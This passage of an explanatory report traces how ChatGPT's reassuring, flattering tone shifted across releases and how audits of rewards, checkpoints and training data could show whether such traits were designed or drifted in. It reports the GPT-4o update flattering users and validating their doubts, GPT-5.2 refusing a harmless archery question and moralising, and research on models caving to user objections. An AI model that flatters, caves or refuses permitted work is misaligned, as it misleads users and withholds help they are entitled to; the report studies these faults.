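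Participants in *PRISM-X* gave higher ratings to conversations with more flattery and relationship-seeking, so a company that watches its ratings has a less innocent reason to leave such habits alone. OpenAI has promised in the Spec not to optimise answers for revenue, or for time on its site that doesn't benefit users. That promise rules out training for a soothing tone to keep people chatting, but it may not require the company to remove one that appeared by accident and that users enjoy.

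Keeping a trait is good evidence that a company accepts it if dated proof shows the company knew about the trait, there was a practical way to remove it, and a later release still had it. It is poor evidence of how the trait began. The trait may have started as a side effect, even if the company is fully responsible for it after deciding to keep it.

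## The reassuring phrases of GPT-5.2 and what releases before and after did

OpenAI has adjusted ChatGPT's tone about a dozen times since April 2025 and described most of the changes in release notes and announcements. These documents show what the company wanted from each version and when it decided one had gone too far. They contain no counts of reassuring phrases, so outsiders can't use them to tell how often any version used such phrases.

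| Date | Version | What OpenAI wrote about tone |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o | More proactive, better at guiding conversations |
| 29 April 2025 | GPT-4o | Return to the earlier, less agreeable version |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better at recognising distress, with supportive and grounding language |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer by default, more conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, better at adapting to context |
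| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Less overbearing, with fewer assumptions about users' emotions |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, better paced |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused, more willing to correct the user |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 | Nothing |

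### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's release note for the 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o mentioned better memory, better problem-solving and "subtle changes" to the way the model responded. Three days later OpenAI was withdrawing the update because the model flattered people and validated their doubts.

Before OpenAI released the model, its automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who chatted with the model felt that it was slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

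The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training and then judged the result partly by the same kind of click. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the update's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It also acknowledged that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have "unintended side effects", so by its own account the sycophancy was a side effect. This explanation is still tentative, because OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effects of the changes it had combined.

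An older OpenAI note shows how a style could drift without anyone choosing it. In August 2024, the company released a version of GPT-4o because users tended to prefer it, but admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. It wrote that measuring such differences was still a research problem.

### Colder, then warmer

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and users soon complained that it was colder than GPT-4o. OpenAI announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier", ForkLog reported. About four months earlier, the company had withdrawn another model for being too supportive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he liked the new version of GPT-5 much better, according to Asianet Newsable, citing CNBC.

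For the October update, clinicians helped OpenAI train GPT-5 Instant to respond to distress. Before the update, ChatGPT passed conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models. Afterwards, it sent many of them to GPT-5 Instant.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a model that was "warmer by default". VentureBeat reported that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, called the more natural and conversational tone the biggest difference from GPT-5. OpenAI illustrated the change with pairs of answers, including one pair written for a stressed user who wants relaxation tips. GPT-5's answer goes straight to a list, while GPT-5.1 Instant's opens with the user's name and the reassurance that the stress is "totally normal" before giving a similar list.

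In another pair, a user has spilled coffee before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 replies that it is really sorry, so the earlier model already showed some warmth. GPT-5.1 Thinking replies that the user's brain is catastrophising, a term from cognitive therapy, then offers to coach them through it and ends with "Take a breath. You're good."

The user with the coffee was upset, so this isn't a case of reassurance spilling over into unemotional conversations. In a third example, about two baseball statistics, GPT-5.1 Thinking opens with a cheerful remark about nerds and offers no reassurance. Judging by the examples it picked, OpenAI wanted the model to normalise the feelings of people who mentioned stress or embarrassment and reassure them, and to be ordinarily friendly to people who wanted a fact.

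By January 2026, ChatGPT was using GPT-5.2, and OpenAI then changed the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant twice. On 22 January it edited the system prompt to make the model more conversational, and on 10 February it released an update that made the tone "more measured and grounded". Altman called the February update "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*.

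### Two answers about San Francisco

Three weeks later, OpenAI replaced the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe", be overbearing, or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The last of these is very nearly a description of spillover. It also says the new model will use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Four months earlier, OpenAI had presented "Take a breath" as part of a good answer to someone embarrassed about a coffee stain.

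To show the difference between GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI published each model's answer to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant began by telling the user that they were not broken. OpenAI called this opening unnecessary and unhelpful, and wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant went straight to the answer.

| | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
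| Opening | "you're not broken, and it's not just you" | Many smart, attractive people struggle there, usually not because anything is wrong with them |
| Reassurance further down | "None of those mean you're unlovable" | "You might not be the problem"; "Not a personal failure" |
| The user's possible part in it | Too narrow a social circle, the wrong places to meet people, the same unavailable type of partner | Only flattering reasons, such as being thoughtful and selective |
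| Ending | Asks for the user's age range, aims and recent experiences | Asks which of four problems the user has |

GPT-5.3's answer drops the words "you're not broken" but opens with the same point about people in general. This is something of an improvement, because the wording no longer implies that the user feared being broken. Further down, the new answer reassures the user at least as often as the old one did.

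The newer answer drops the therapeutic opening but is more flattering. GPT-5.2 suggested three things the user might be doing wrong, while GPT-5.3 attributed the problem to the city, timing and chance, and said that dating there is harder for "high-quality people". *What Users Cannot See* found that GPT-5.6 also sided with users, mostly by accepting their view of events rather than through emotional language.

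OpenAI offered the new answer as an example of good tone, so it evidently accepted reassurance in the middle and at the end. It objected to an opening that assumed too much. The question is a borderline case, because a person who asks why they can't find love may well be sad, although this user hadn't said so.

The comparison can't show how the two models usually behave, because it consists of one answer from each, both chosen by OpenAI. If both models opened half of their answers to this question with "you're not broken", a randomly chosen pair would still have a one in four chance of showing the old model using that opening and the new one not using it.

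The models may also have had different information. GPT-5.3's answer mentions that the user is about to move to New York, a detail that isn't in the question. The model probably had access to earlier conversations, though it may have invented the move. GPT-5.2's answer shows no sign of such access. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the GPT-5.2 answer came before or after the February update. If it came after, making the model "more measured" hadn't removed the phrase.

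### Where the phrases might have come from

OpenAI said it cut back the phrases because users had complained, but it did not explain how GPT-5.2 acquired them. After the GPT-4o update, it had named a reward signal, but the GPT-5.3 announcement mentions no training data, reward or prompt that might have been responsible.

Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* describes users who felt "infantilized" because ChatGPT treated them as if they were panicking when they only wanted information. Some cancelled their subscriptions over what the article calls the therapy-speak tone. It also says the phrases were supposed to calm users down. That is a reasonable reading of "Take a breath", but it assumes that somebody chose the phrase for a purpose. Hall, in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’*, notes that the formulaic replies had become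 a source of memes but does not say what caused them.

The dates fit the theory that the October distress training spread to ordinary questions, as "goblin" did. A few months after that training, users were complaining that GPT-5 Instant's successor tried to ground people who were already calm. "Stop. Take a breath." is also a more natural thing to say to someone who seems to be panicking than to someone who merely seems to need a friend.

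GPT-5.1 came between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI had deliberately made it warmer. Its showcase answers already contained "Take a breath" and "You're not an idiot", which has the same form as "you're not broken". The phrases in GPT-5.2 could have come from that work even if nobody had trained GPT-5 to respond to distress. The January system prompt could also be the source, although OpenAI hasn't published its wording in the notes. User feedback seems a less likely source than it was for GPT-4o, because the users who spoke up hated these phrases, though those who clicked thumbs-up without commenting may have felt differently.

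A more general caution might also explain the phrases. OpenAI conceded in its GPT-5.3 announcement that GPT-5.2 refused harmless questions and moralised before answering. In OpenAI's example, a user wants help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant starts with what it won't do, because the calculation could make a weapon more effective, and ends by asking whether the request is for a game, a story, physics or real archery. The model responded to problems that neither user had mentioned, treating the archer as a possible danger to others and the single person in San Francisco as fragile.

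The published examples fit a model that is too quick to treat users as distressed slightly better than one that consoles everybody. In the announcements of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 and the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6, models answer questions about baseball, archery, summer travel and a bicycle ride without consoling the user. The consoling answers all went to people who mentioned stress, embarrassment or their love lives. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI chose these questions to show off other things.

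### How false alarms add up

If GPT-5.2 mistook calm people for distressed ones, it may have done so more often than the earlier example's one false alarm per thousand ordinary messages. Suppose, again without measurements, that 0.15% of conversations involve distress, and that the model detects it in 95% of those and wrongly detects it in 2% of the others.

Out of 100,000 conversations, 150 involve distress, and the model comforts about 142 of those users. It also comforts 2% of the remaining 99,850, which is 1,997 people. About 93% of its comforting replies therefore go to people who are not in distress. In general:

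`misplaced share = (1 − p) × f / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)`

*p* is the share of conversations that involve distress, *d* is the share of those that the model detects, and *f* is the false alarm rate. Because *p* is so small, *d* has little effect on the misplaced share, which would still be 93% with perfect detection.

Most of the comfort is misplaced, but 98% of ordinary conversations contain none of it, so this result is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would notice it. The last column of the next table is for a person who has ten ordinary conversations a week.

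| Conversations with distress | False alarm rate | Comforting replies that are misplaced | How often this person gets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 41% | Every two years |
| 0.15% | 2% | 93% | Every five weeks |
| 0.15% | 10% | 99% | Every week |
| 5% | 2% | 29% | Every five weeks |

A rate of once in five weeks would not make ChatGPT sound like a therapist to most people, but it could still produce plenty of screenshots. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had one conversation in a week, a 2% false alarm rate would produce about 10 million misplaced replies that week.

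The 0.15% is the weakest assumption. It is OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly *users* who show explicit signs of suicide risk, not the share of conversations that involve any kind of distress. If training taught the model to comfort everyone who is sad, lonely or worried, the last row may be more accurate, and most of the comfort would then go to people who had some use for it.

The calculation also holds only if the model first detects distress and then comforts the users it identifies as distressed. Training could instead have made "you're not broken" more likely in every kind of answer, in which case the idea of a false alarm rate wouldn't apply. Researchers could test this by asking the model many kinds of question. False alarms should cluster around questions that resemble a cry for help, such as the one about San Francisco, whereas a general change of style should also produce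 some reassurance in answers about unrelated topics such as bread.

### From GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2

Later changes dealt with other irritations. Two weeks after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated it to cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…". In May 2026 it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default, with more personalisation and fewer emoji. Axios noted in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can trigger a backlash. Android Authority reported that OpenAI described one update to that model as making it "more fun to talk to". The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want* that an update is meant to help the model find the goal behind a question and change its approach when the user objects.

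OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) comes closest to addressing the older problem of flattery. It promises "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful" and a more consistent tone between quick and slow answers. Its example is about whether a cyclist will get wet on the way to the beach. Neither the old answer nor the new one offers comfort, but the complaints about comforting language were not about questions like this.

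The GPT-6 models reached ordinary chats on 7 October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe answers that combine text with diagrams and calculators, and a model that can start to answer while it is still thinking. They don't mention warmth or reassurance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, presents the current models as tools for professional work. The tone may still have changed, since the release note for the sycophantic GPT-4o didn't mention flattery either.

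*OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of GPT-5.6 thought GPT-6.2 was inferior and found the change painful. Users also complained about how ChatGPT used their names. In September, some objected that it began nearly every answer with their name. After GPT-6.2 arrived, others found that it no longer used their names at all. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Justin Bleuel, who explained that the company had asked the previous model to use names less often and had "overcorrected". OpenAI began releasing a fix in December.

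This case is better documented than the reassuring phrases, because OpenAI has said both what it asked for and what it got. The company wanted fewer names, and their near disappearance was a side effect. The case also shows how a correction meant for one model can become a fault in the next. If reassurance turns out to be rarer in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-5.2, OpenAI may have intended that, or it may have overcorrected again.

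### What a proper measurement would need

Complaints can't establish how the tone changed, because they reflect how much a phrase annoys people, not how often ChatGPT uses it. A condescending-sounding phrase in one answer out of a hundred can cause more anger than a habit in every third answer. Different people also complain about different things, so ChatGPT can seem too warm and too cold within a few months without having changed much. ChatGPT also has so many users that rare reactions are easy to find. If one in a million of its billion weekly users in August 2026 had posted a complaint, there would have been a thousand posts.

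According to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users insisted that the flattery was as bad as ever. A reporter who tried five ways of provoking it disagreed, though five tries are too few to prove the users wrong.

A proper time series would put the same questions, in the same words, to every release. Some should be neutral, such as why a loaf came out dense. Others should ask the same thing with a feeling attached, for example from a baker who has just lost a job over the loaf. A third group should be borderline, like the question about San Francisco, because a detector of distress would make most of its mistakes there. Researchers should probably keep some questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

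The same model name can refer to different models. OpenAI's February update replaced the model behind "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" but kept the name, so an answer labelled GPT-5.2 Instant could come from at least two models. In August 2026, OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for chat but left the version for office work and coding unchanged. Each answer therefore needs a date and a record of whether it came from ChatGPT or the API. ChatGPT adds its own system prompt and may add a user's settings and memories, while developers who use the API write their own instructions. Testing both would help show whether a phrase came from the model or the prompt.

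Researchers also have to collect answers while a model is still available. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT four months after releasing it, and scheduled GPT-5.2 Instant for retirement on 3 June 2026. Anyone studying GPT-5.2's manner in ChatGPT now has to rely on saved conversations, and people are more likely to save the annoying ones.

A model rarely gives the same answer twice, so one answer per question isn't enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of neutral answers that contain validation, researchers would need about 435 independent answers from each version. For a fall from 2% to 1%, they would need about 2,300. Asking several hundred questions a few times each would be much better than asking one question 2,300 times, which might give a result peculiar to that question.

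The people who mark the answers should not know which version wrote them, because someone who has read about "you're not broken" will look harder for it in GPT-5.2. Marking by a language model is cheaper, but if researchers switch to a newer model halfway through, a change in the marker could look like a change in ChatGPT. They can avoid this by storing all the answers and marking them again with the new model. Validation is difficult to mark in any case. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings of validation agreed only moderately with human ratings.

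No public series of this kind seems to exist for ChatGPT. The template study comes fairly close, because it covers GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o with the same list of tactics, but it used different posts and markers for the two models and included only people who wanted support. Huang and Cai used the right design, testing hundreds of successive checkpoints of open models, but they measured a different habit, how easily the models give in. *FIGS* puts current models through the same conversations, but compares them at only one point in time. OpenAI's own pairs of answers use the same question for both models, but the question changes at the next release, so the pairs don't form a series.

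OpenAI is much better placed than anyone else to count reassuring phrases across releases. It has the old models and the conversations, and it has already done such a count for "goblin". After the GPT-4o update, it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about personality block a release. But a sycophancy test could easily miss "you're not broken", since the phrase may be true and doesn't agree with anything the user said. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3, it admitted that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks".

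## How an audit can tell design from drift

Counting phrases across releases would show when a habit grew, but finding its cause requires examining the training. OpenAI did this when ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, and its April 2026 report is the fullest public account of how a commercial assistant picked up a verbal habit. The report covers words for creatures rather than therapeutic speech, but most of its steps would also work on a reassuring phrase, and a company could add the steps OpenAI left out.

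### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The investigation began after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming at the time. OpenAI does not discuss the overfamiliarity again in its account, although it is closer to therapeutic speech than the use of these two words.

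With GPT-5.4, goblins became more common again, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. If the model had merely picked up an internet fashion, the word should have appeared fairly evenly across ChatGPT. Instead, 66.7% of mentions came from the optional Nerdy personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses. Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses gives a relative rate for each group:

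`Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7`

`everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342`

`26.7 / 0.342 = 78`

Answers given with the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. This alone didn't prove that the personality caused the difference, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI got around that problem by comparing outputs for the same task. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives that percentage is 21, with higher scores in 16. Even with so few, a reward unaffected by the words would produce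 a result at least this lopsided in their favour only about once in 75 audits, assuming the datasets were independent. OpenAI also doesn't say how much higher the scores were. The outputs with those words may also have been more playful in other ways, and that may have raised their scores.

The words also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, probably partly because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as examples to imitate. When OpenAI searched the examples used for GPT-5.5, it found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". Further searching also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

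OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality alone should have cut goblin mentions by about two thirds, if Nerdy users then saw them at the same rate as everyone else. Mentions did drop in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". About five months after its first count, OpenAI was still using a prompt to suppress the habit in its newest model.

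OpenAI does not report testing this explanation by training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. It also removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so a later fall in goblins wouldn't show which change caused it. The explanation is still convincing, because the concentration, the reward scores and the spread during training all fit it.

### Following one reassuring phrase

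Suppose a company notices that its assistant often writes "you're not alone in this". The company wants to know whether it caused this and whether it meant to. The figures in this example are invented.

The company first defines the marker it will count. It includes both "you are not alone" and "lots of people go through this", since they serve the same purpose. It excludes literal uses, such as telling a taxpayer that other investors in a scheme received the same letter, which are like the legitimate mentions of frogs in OpenAI's case. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that is "only weakly tied to local communicative need". By that definition, "you are not alone" may be a tic in an answer about bread but not in a reply to a widow. The company should settle its list before it counts anything, because a search through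 1,000 phrases at the usual 5% significance threshold would flag about 50 by chance even if none had changed.

**An audit can measure the phrase in both emotional and neutral contexts.** The company puts the same questions to the old and new versions of its assistant. The share of answers containing the phrase has risen from 12% to 36% for upset users and from 1% to 3% for neutral questions. Both rates have tripled, much as mentions of goblins rose by similar proportions with and without the Nerdy prompt. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* also recommends a baseline of writing with a similar purpose and audience. For the neutral questions, that could be answers by human experts, who would probably almost never use the phrase.

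**The audit checks where the phrase is most common.** The assistant's optional Supportive setting accounts for 4% of answers but 50% of the mentions. By the same arithmetic as before, the phrase is 24 times as common there as elsewhere. But people who choose that setting probably have more troubles to talk about, so the company asks the neutral questions again with the setting switched on. The phrase appears in 20% of answers instead of 3%, which shows that the setting itself makes a difference.

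**The company compares rewards for matched answers.** It scores thousands of answers with and without the phrase, using every reward from its training. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models with similar controlled rewrites that raise or lower one attribute of an answer at a time. This isolates the attribute's effect better than comparing answers that happened to contain a goblin with answers that didn't. A third version should contain a neutral sentence of the same length as the phrase, because the reward may be higher for longer answers. In this example, the reward for the Supportive setting adds 0.4 points for the phrase and 0.1 for the neutral sentence. The other rewards score all three versions the same.

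**Check successive checkpoints.** If the Supportive reward is responsible, the phrase should become more common after the company starts using it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide an exact way to account for each step. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't target it but training makes it more or less common anyway. For a trait that can be read off the answer itself, the change in one step is

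`change in trait level = Cov(ω, s)`

Here *s* is 1 if an answer contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and *ω* is the factor by which the step changed that answer's probability. Cov, the covariance, is positive when answers with the phrase gained probability on average. Suppose 10% of answers contain the phrase, and one step makes them 1.2 times as likely overall. Then the covariance is 0.02 and the share rises to 12%. George Price derived the same formula for natural selection, and it holds whether or not the reward had anything to do with the phrase. It can't be used to predict the next step or to explain why those answers gained probability.

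**The company retrains the model without the suspected signal**, a step that OpenAI's account lacks. The company goes back to a checkpoint from before the Supportive reward and repeats the training in three ways, three times each.

| Training | Neutral answers with the phrase, in three runs |
|---|---|
| Everything included | 3%, 2%, 4% |
| Supportive reward removed | 1%, 1%, 1% |
| A different reward removed | 3%, 3%, 2% |

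The last row is a control. Without it, the company couldn't rule out that removing any reward would make the phrase less common.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows why both the control and the repeated runs are needed. Nautiyal trained a small model to answer a nonsense word, "frobnitz", with another, "QZXBT", so he knew which training answers were responsible. In an early version of the experiment, he removed those answers and retrained. The rate of the behaviour fell by 15 to 35 percentage points across all three runs, while removing the same number of other answers changed nothing.

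Methods that save computation by skipping retraining did worse. They use the change each training answer made to the model to try to calculate how much that answer contributed to the behaviour. In two of the three runs of Nautiyal's main experiment, ranking the training steps by the size of the change, without considering the behaviour, did at least as well as the best of these methods. Although the three runs used identical settings, the finished models gave the planted answer to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

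**The company then compares the result with goals dated before training.** It now knows that the Supportive reward made the phrase more common, but not whether anyone wanted that. To find out, it should check the internal versions of the guidelines and judge rubrics in force when training began, since companies often publish such documents months later.

### Reading the results

| | Specified trait | Side effect | Unspecified drift |
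|---|---|---|---|
| Where the phrase is common | Mainly in the situations the goal describes | Also in neutral answers | No consistent pattern |
| Matched answers | A reward favours the phrase, and its criteria ask for normalising | A reward favours the phrase, but its criteria ask only for support | No reward consistently favours it |
| Checkpoints | It rises once training towards the goal starts | It rises once training towards the goal starts | It rises at different points, or only in some runs |
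| Retraining | It falls without the signal | It falls without the signal | Removing any one suspect makes little difference |
| Earlier written goals | They ask for the phrase or for what it does | They ask for something broader | They ask for nothing related |

Retraining gives the same result whether a trait was specified or is a side effect, so only the company's documents can distinguish the two. Suppose the company had written, before training, that the assistant should tell people in hardship that others have been through the same. "You're not alone in this" would then be a specified trait in answers to upset users but a side effect in answers about bread. If the guideline had asked only for "a supportive tone", the phrase would be a side effect in both kinds of answer.

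The documents can mislead too. The company might have asked for exactly this phrase in its guidelines, then found that removing the reward written to encourage it changed nothing. In that case, the company wanted the phrase but the model learned it some other way, perhaps from an older model's answers, and a reader couldn't tell this from the guidelines alone.

Unspecified drift is the hardest verdict to establish because it depends on finding no other explanation. Part of it may be chance. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When 75% or 90% of the hints were right, two of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint in a later test, and the third did not. When half the hints were right, one of three runs produced such a model. The recipe was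 the same each time, so a company that trained only once could have got either model. If the use of "you're not alone in this" varied that much between identical runs, looking for the decision that caused it would be a waste of time.

### When there is no phrase to remove

"You're not alone in this" is a convenient example because a program can search for the phrase. An attitude, such as treating every user as fragile, is harder to find because it can be worded in many ways. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced an attitude that was almost invisible in the training data. They asked models factual questions and objected when the answers were correct. OLMo 3 7B gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after the imitation stage and 32% of the time after the preference stage.

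The preference data contained hardly any conversations of this kind. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11. None of these showed the model giving in. The preferred answers also agreed with users no more than the rejected ones did. When only one of two answers accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. Anyone reading this data for sycophancy would probably have approved it.

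The cause was which models had written the answers. For about half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote all the preferred answers and a very small one wrote all the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to cave in when a user objected. Preference training makes a model more like the writer of the preferred answers and less like the writer of the rejected ones, apparently even in a trait that neither had shown in those answers. When Blank and colleagues trained on that half alone, the model caved in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected labels.

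Swapping the labels was far more informative than filtering. Blank and colleagues also used a method that looks for examples whose effect on the model's activations resembles the unwanted behaviour. They removed up to 60,000 of the suspected examples, and the model still gave in about as often. The same method had worked on a different problem, described in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. OLMo 2 7B had learned during preference training to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Filtering out the flagged data and retraining reduced this significantly, by 63% according to Blank and colleagues.

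The closest test of therapeutic speech had a similar result. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven habits of OLMo 3, including telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. They trained a low-compute version of the model on about 25,000 examples. Only roughly 50 of these (about 0.2%) combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". They then used several methods to pick the 10% of examples most likely to be responsible for the habit, removed them and retrained. The new model validated feelings about as much as one retrained without a random 10%.

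A model trained only on coding problems also picked up the habit, though less strongly. Rosser and Lee suggest that training on almost any assistant-like text may bring out a whole character that the model already contains, including its habit of validating feelings. This resembles Marks and colleagues' account of how examples select a character. But Rosser and Lee also gave the earlier checkpoint and the published assistant the start of an answer, cut off just before the validation, and the results suggested that the assistant had learned this habit in the imitation stage. Most of the other habits already seemed to be present in the earlier checkpoint.

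The filter's failure is weaker evidence than it seems. The language model that judged the training examples had instructions to look for deference, hedging and uncritical compliance, so it could easily have missed a comforting sentence. Rosser and Lee do not report the obvious simpler test of deleting the 50 or so examples that contain the phrase. Their cheap model also gave a usable answer only about half the time, compared with 98% for the published version. And because the test questions came from people in distress, the experiment provides little evidence about spillover.

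### Several causes, and repairs that miss

In the imaginary company's model, the phrase had only one cause. In a real model, the Supportive reward and the example answers might each be enough to produce it. Removing either one alone would then change nothing, so the company would rule out both and wrongly conclude that the phrase had drifted in. To avoid this mistake, it would have to remove both at once. Five possible causes can be present or absent in 32 combinations, so training three models for each would take 96 runs, and few companies would pay for that to remove a slightly annoying sentence.

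Datasets do interact in practice. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined Tülu 3, a model whose developers released all its training data. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model replied that he hadn't. They traced this to about 250 examples that corrected false claims, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model had learned to deny anything asked in that form. Those examples belonged to a set of about 11,000 that taught the model to push back against users. Leaving out the whole set made the model less likely to deny true facts in general.

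Murray and colleagues could reduce the error by removing the examples that caused it or by adding questions about real inventors with correct answers. The second fix would suit therapeutic speech well, because a company that wants its assistant to comfort the bereaved can keep its examples of comforting and add ordinary questions with plain answers, including some questions that resemble a cry for help but aren't. That might teach the model when to offer comfort as well as how to do it.

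A repair that targets only the phrase may leave the attitude intact. An assistant that has learned not to write "you're not alone in this" can still write "many people feel this way". The GPT-5.3 answer about San Francisco dropped "you're not broken" but still reassured the user. After a repair, a company should also have people or a model judge whether the answers offer unwanted comfort in any wording. Rosser and Lee's scale could be a starting point. It runs from −5, for an answer that deals only with the facts, to +5, for one that prominently tells users their feelings are valid.

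### What outsiders can do

Outsiders can carry out most of the procedure on an open model. The institute Ai2 publishes the preferred and rejected answers it used to train OLMo 3, along with intermediate checkpoints and training recipes. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less of this material for ChatGPT and Claude.

| Step | OLMo 3 | ChatGPT or Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Count the phrase in both contexts | Possible | Possible while the model is available |
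| Find where it concentrates | In the answers and the training data | Only in the answers to their own prompts |
| Compare matched answers | Possible for preference training | Not possible with the company's rewards |
| Check checkpoints | Possible | Only between releases |
| Retrain without a suspect | Possible, at a cost | Not possible |
| Compare with earlier goals | Published recipes | Published documents, which may be late |

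OLMo 3's preference stage uses no separate reward model, but its checkpoints can stand in for one. Direct preference optimisation has an implicit reward:

`reward = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)`

Researchers could calculate this for an answer about dense bread with and without "you're not alone in this". If training made the version with the phrase five times as likely as before and the plain version twice as likely, the phrase gained β × ln(5/2), or about 0.9β. The calculation requires only the two checkpoints and a modest computer, and it would measure preference training's effect on the phrase even if nothing in the training data looked suspicious.

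Several reward models are also public. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined one of them, RM-Mistral-7B, by generating explanations for its scores on 50 pairs of answers, then checking those explanations against altered answers. This identified six likely weaknesses, including a tendency to give polished or prestigious language higher scores. Researchers could use the same method to check whether the model also scores reassurance higher, though the result would apply to that model and not to the ones OpenAI or Anthropic use.

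With commercial assistants, outsiders can at least search for the situations that trigger the habit. Murray and colleagues built a tool for such searches, called SURF, that doesn't need access to a model's internals. It combines features of prompts, such as "mentions a deadline" or "uses formal words", has a language model write prompts with those features, and concentrates on the combinations that most often produce a chosen fault. They used it to look for faults such as needless code and unwarranted refusals. In one case, a user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, and the model treated the message as a riddle about a donkey. The user needed some sympathy and got none, which is the reverse of spillover. An auditor could use SURF to look for unrequested comfort instead. Because it seeks out the worst cases, it would show what triggers the habit but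 not how often ordinary users encounter it.

A companion tool, TURF, traces a fault back to training data. It found, for example, that Tülu 3 writes unwanted code in response to formal language partly because 85% of the uses of "elucidate" in its training data came from one set of coding problems. But the tool only works if the data is public, so nobody outside Anthropic could do the same for the donkey.

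The public has to take developers' audits largely on trust, because only the developers have the data, rewards and checkpoints needed to repeat them. OpenAI chose to publish the goblin investigation, which is funny and does the company little harm. An investigation that traced flattery to a reward for keeping users happy would be more awkward to release.

### Setting a grader against a user

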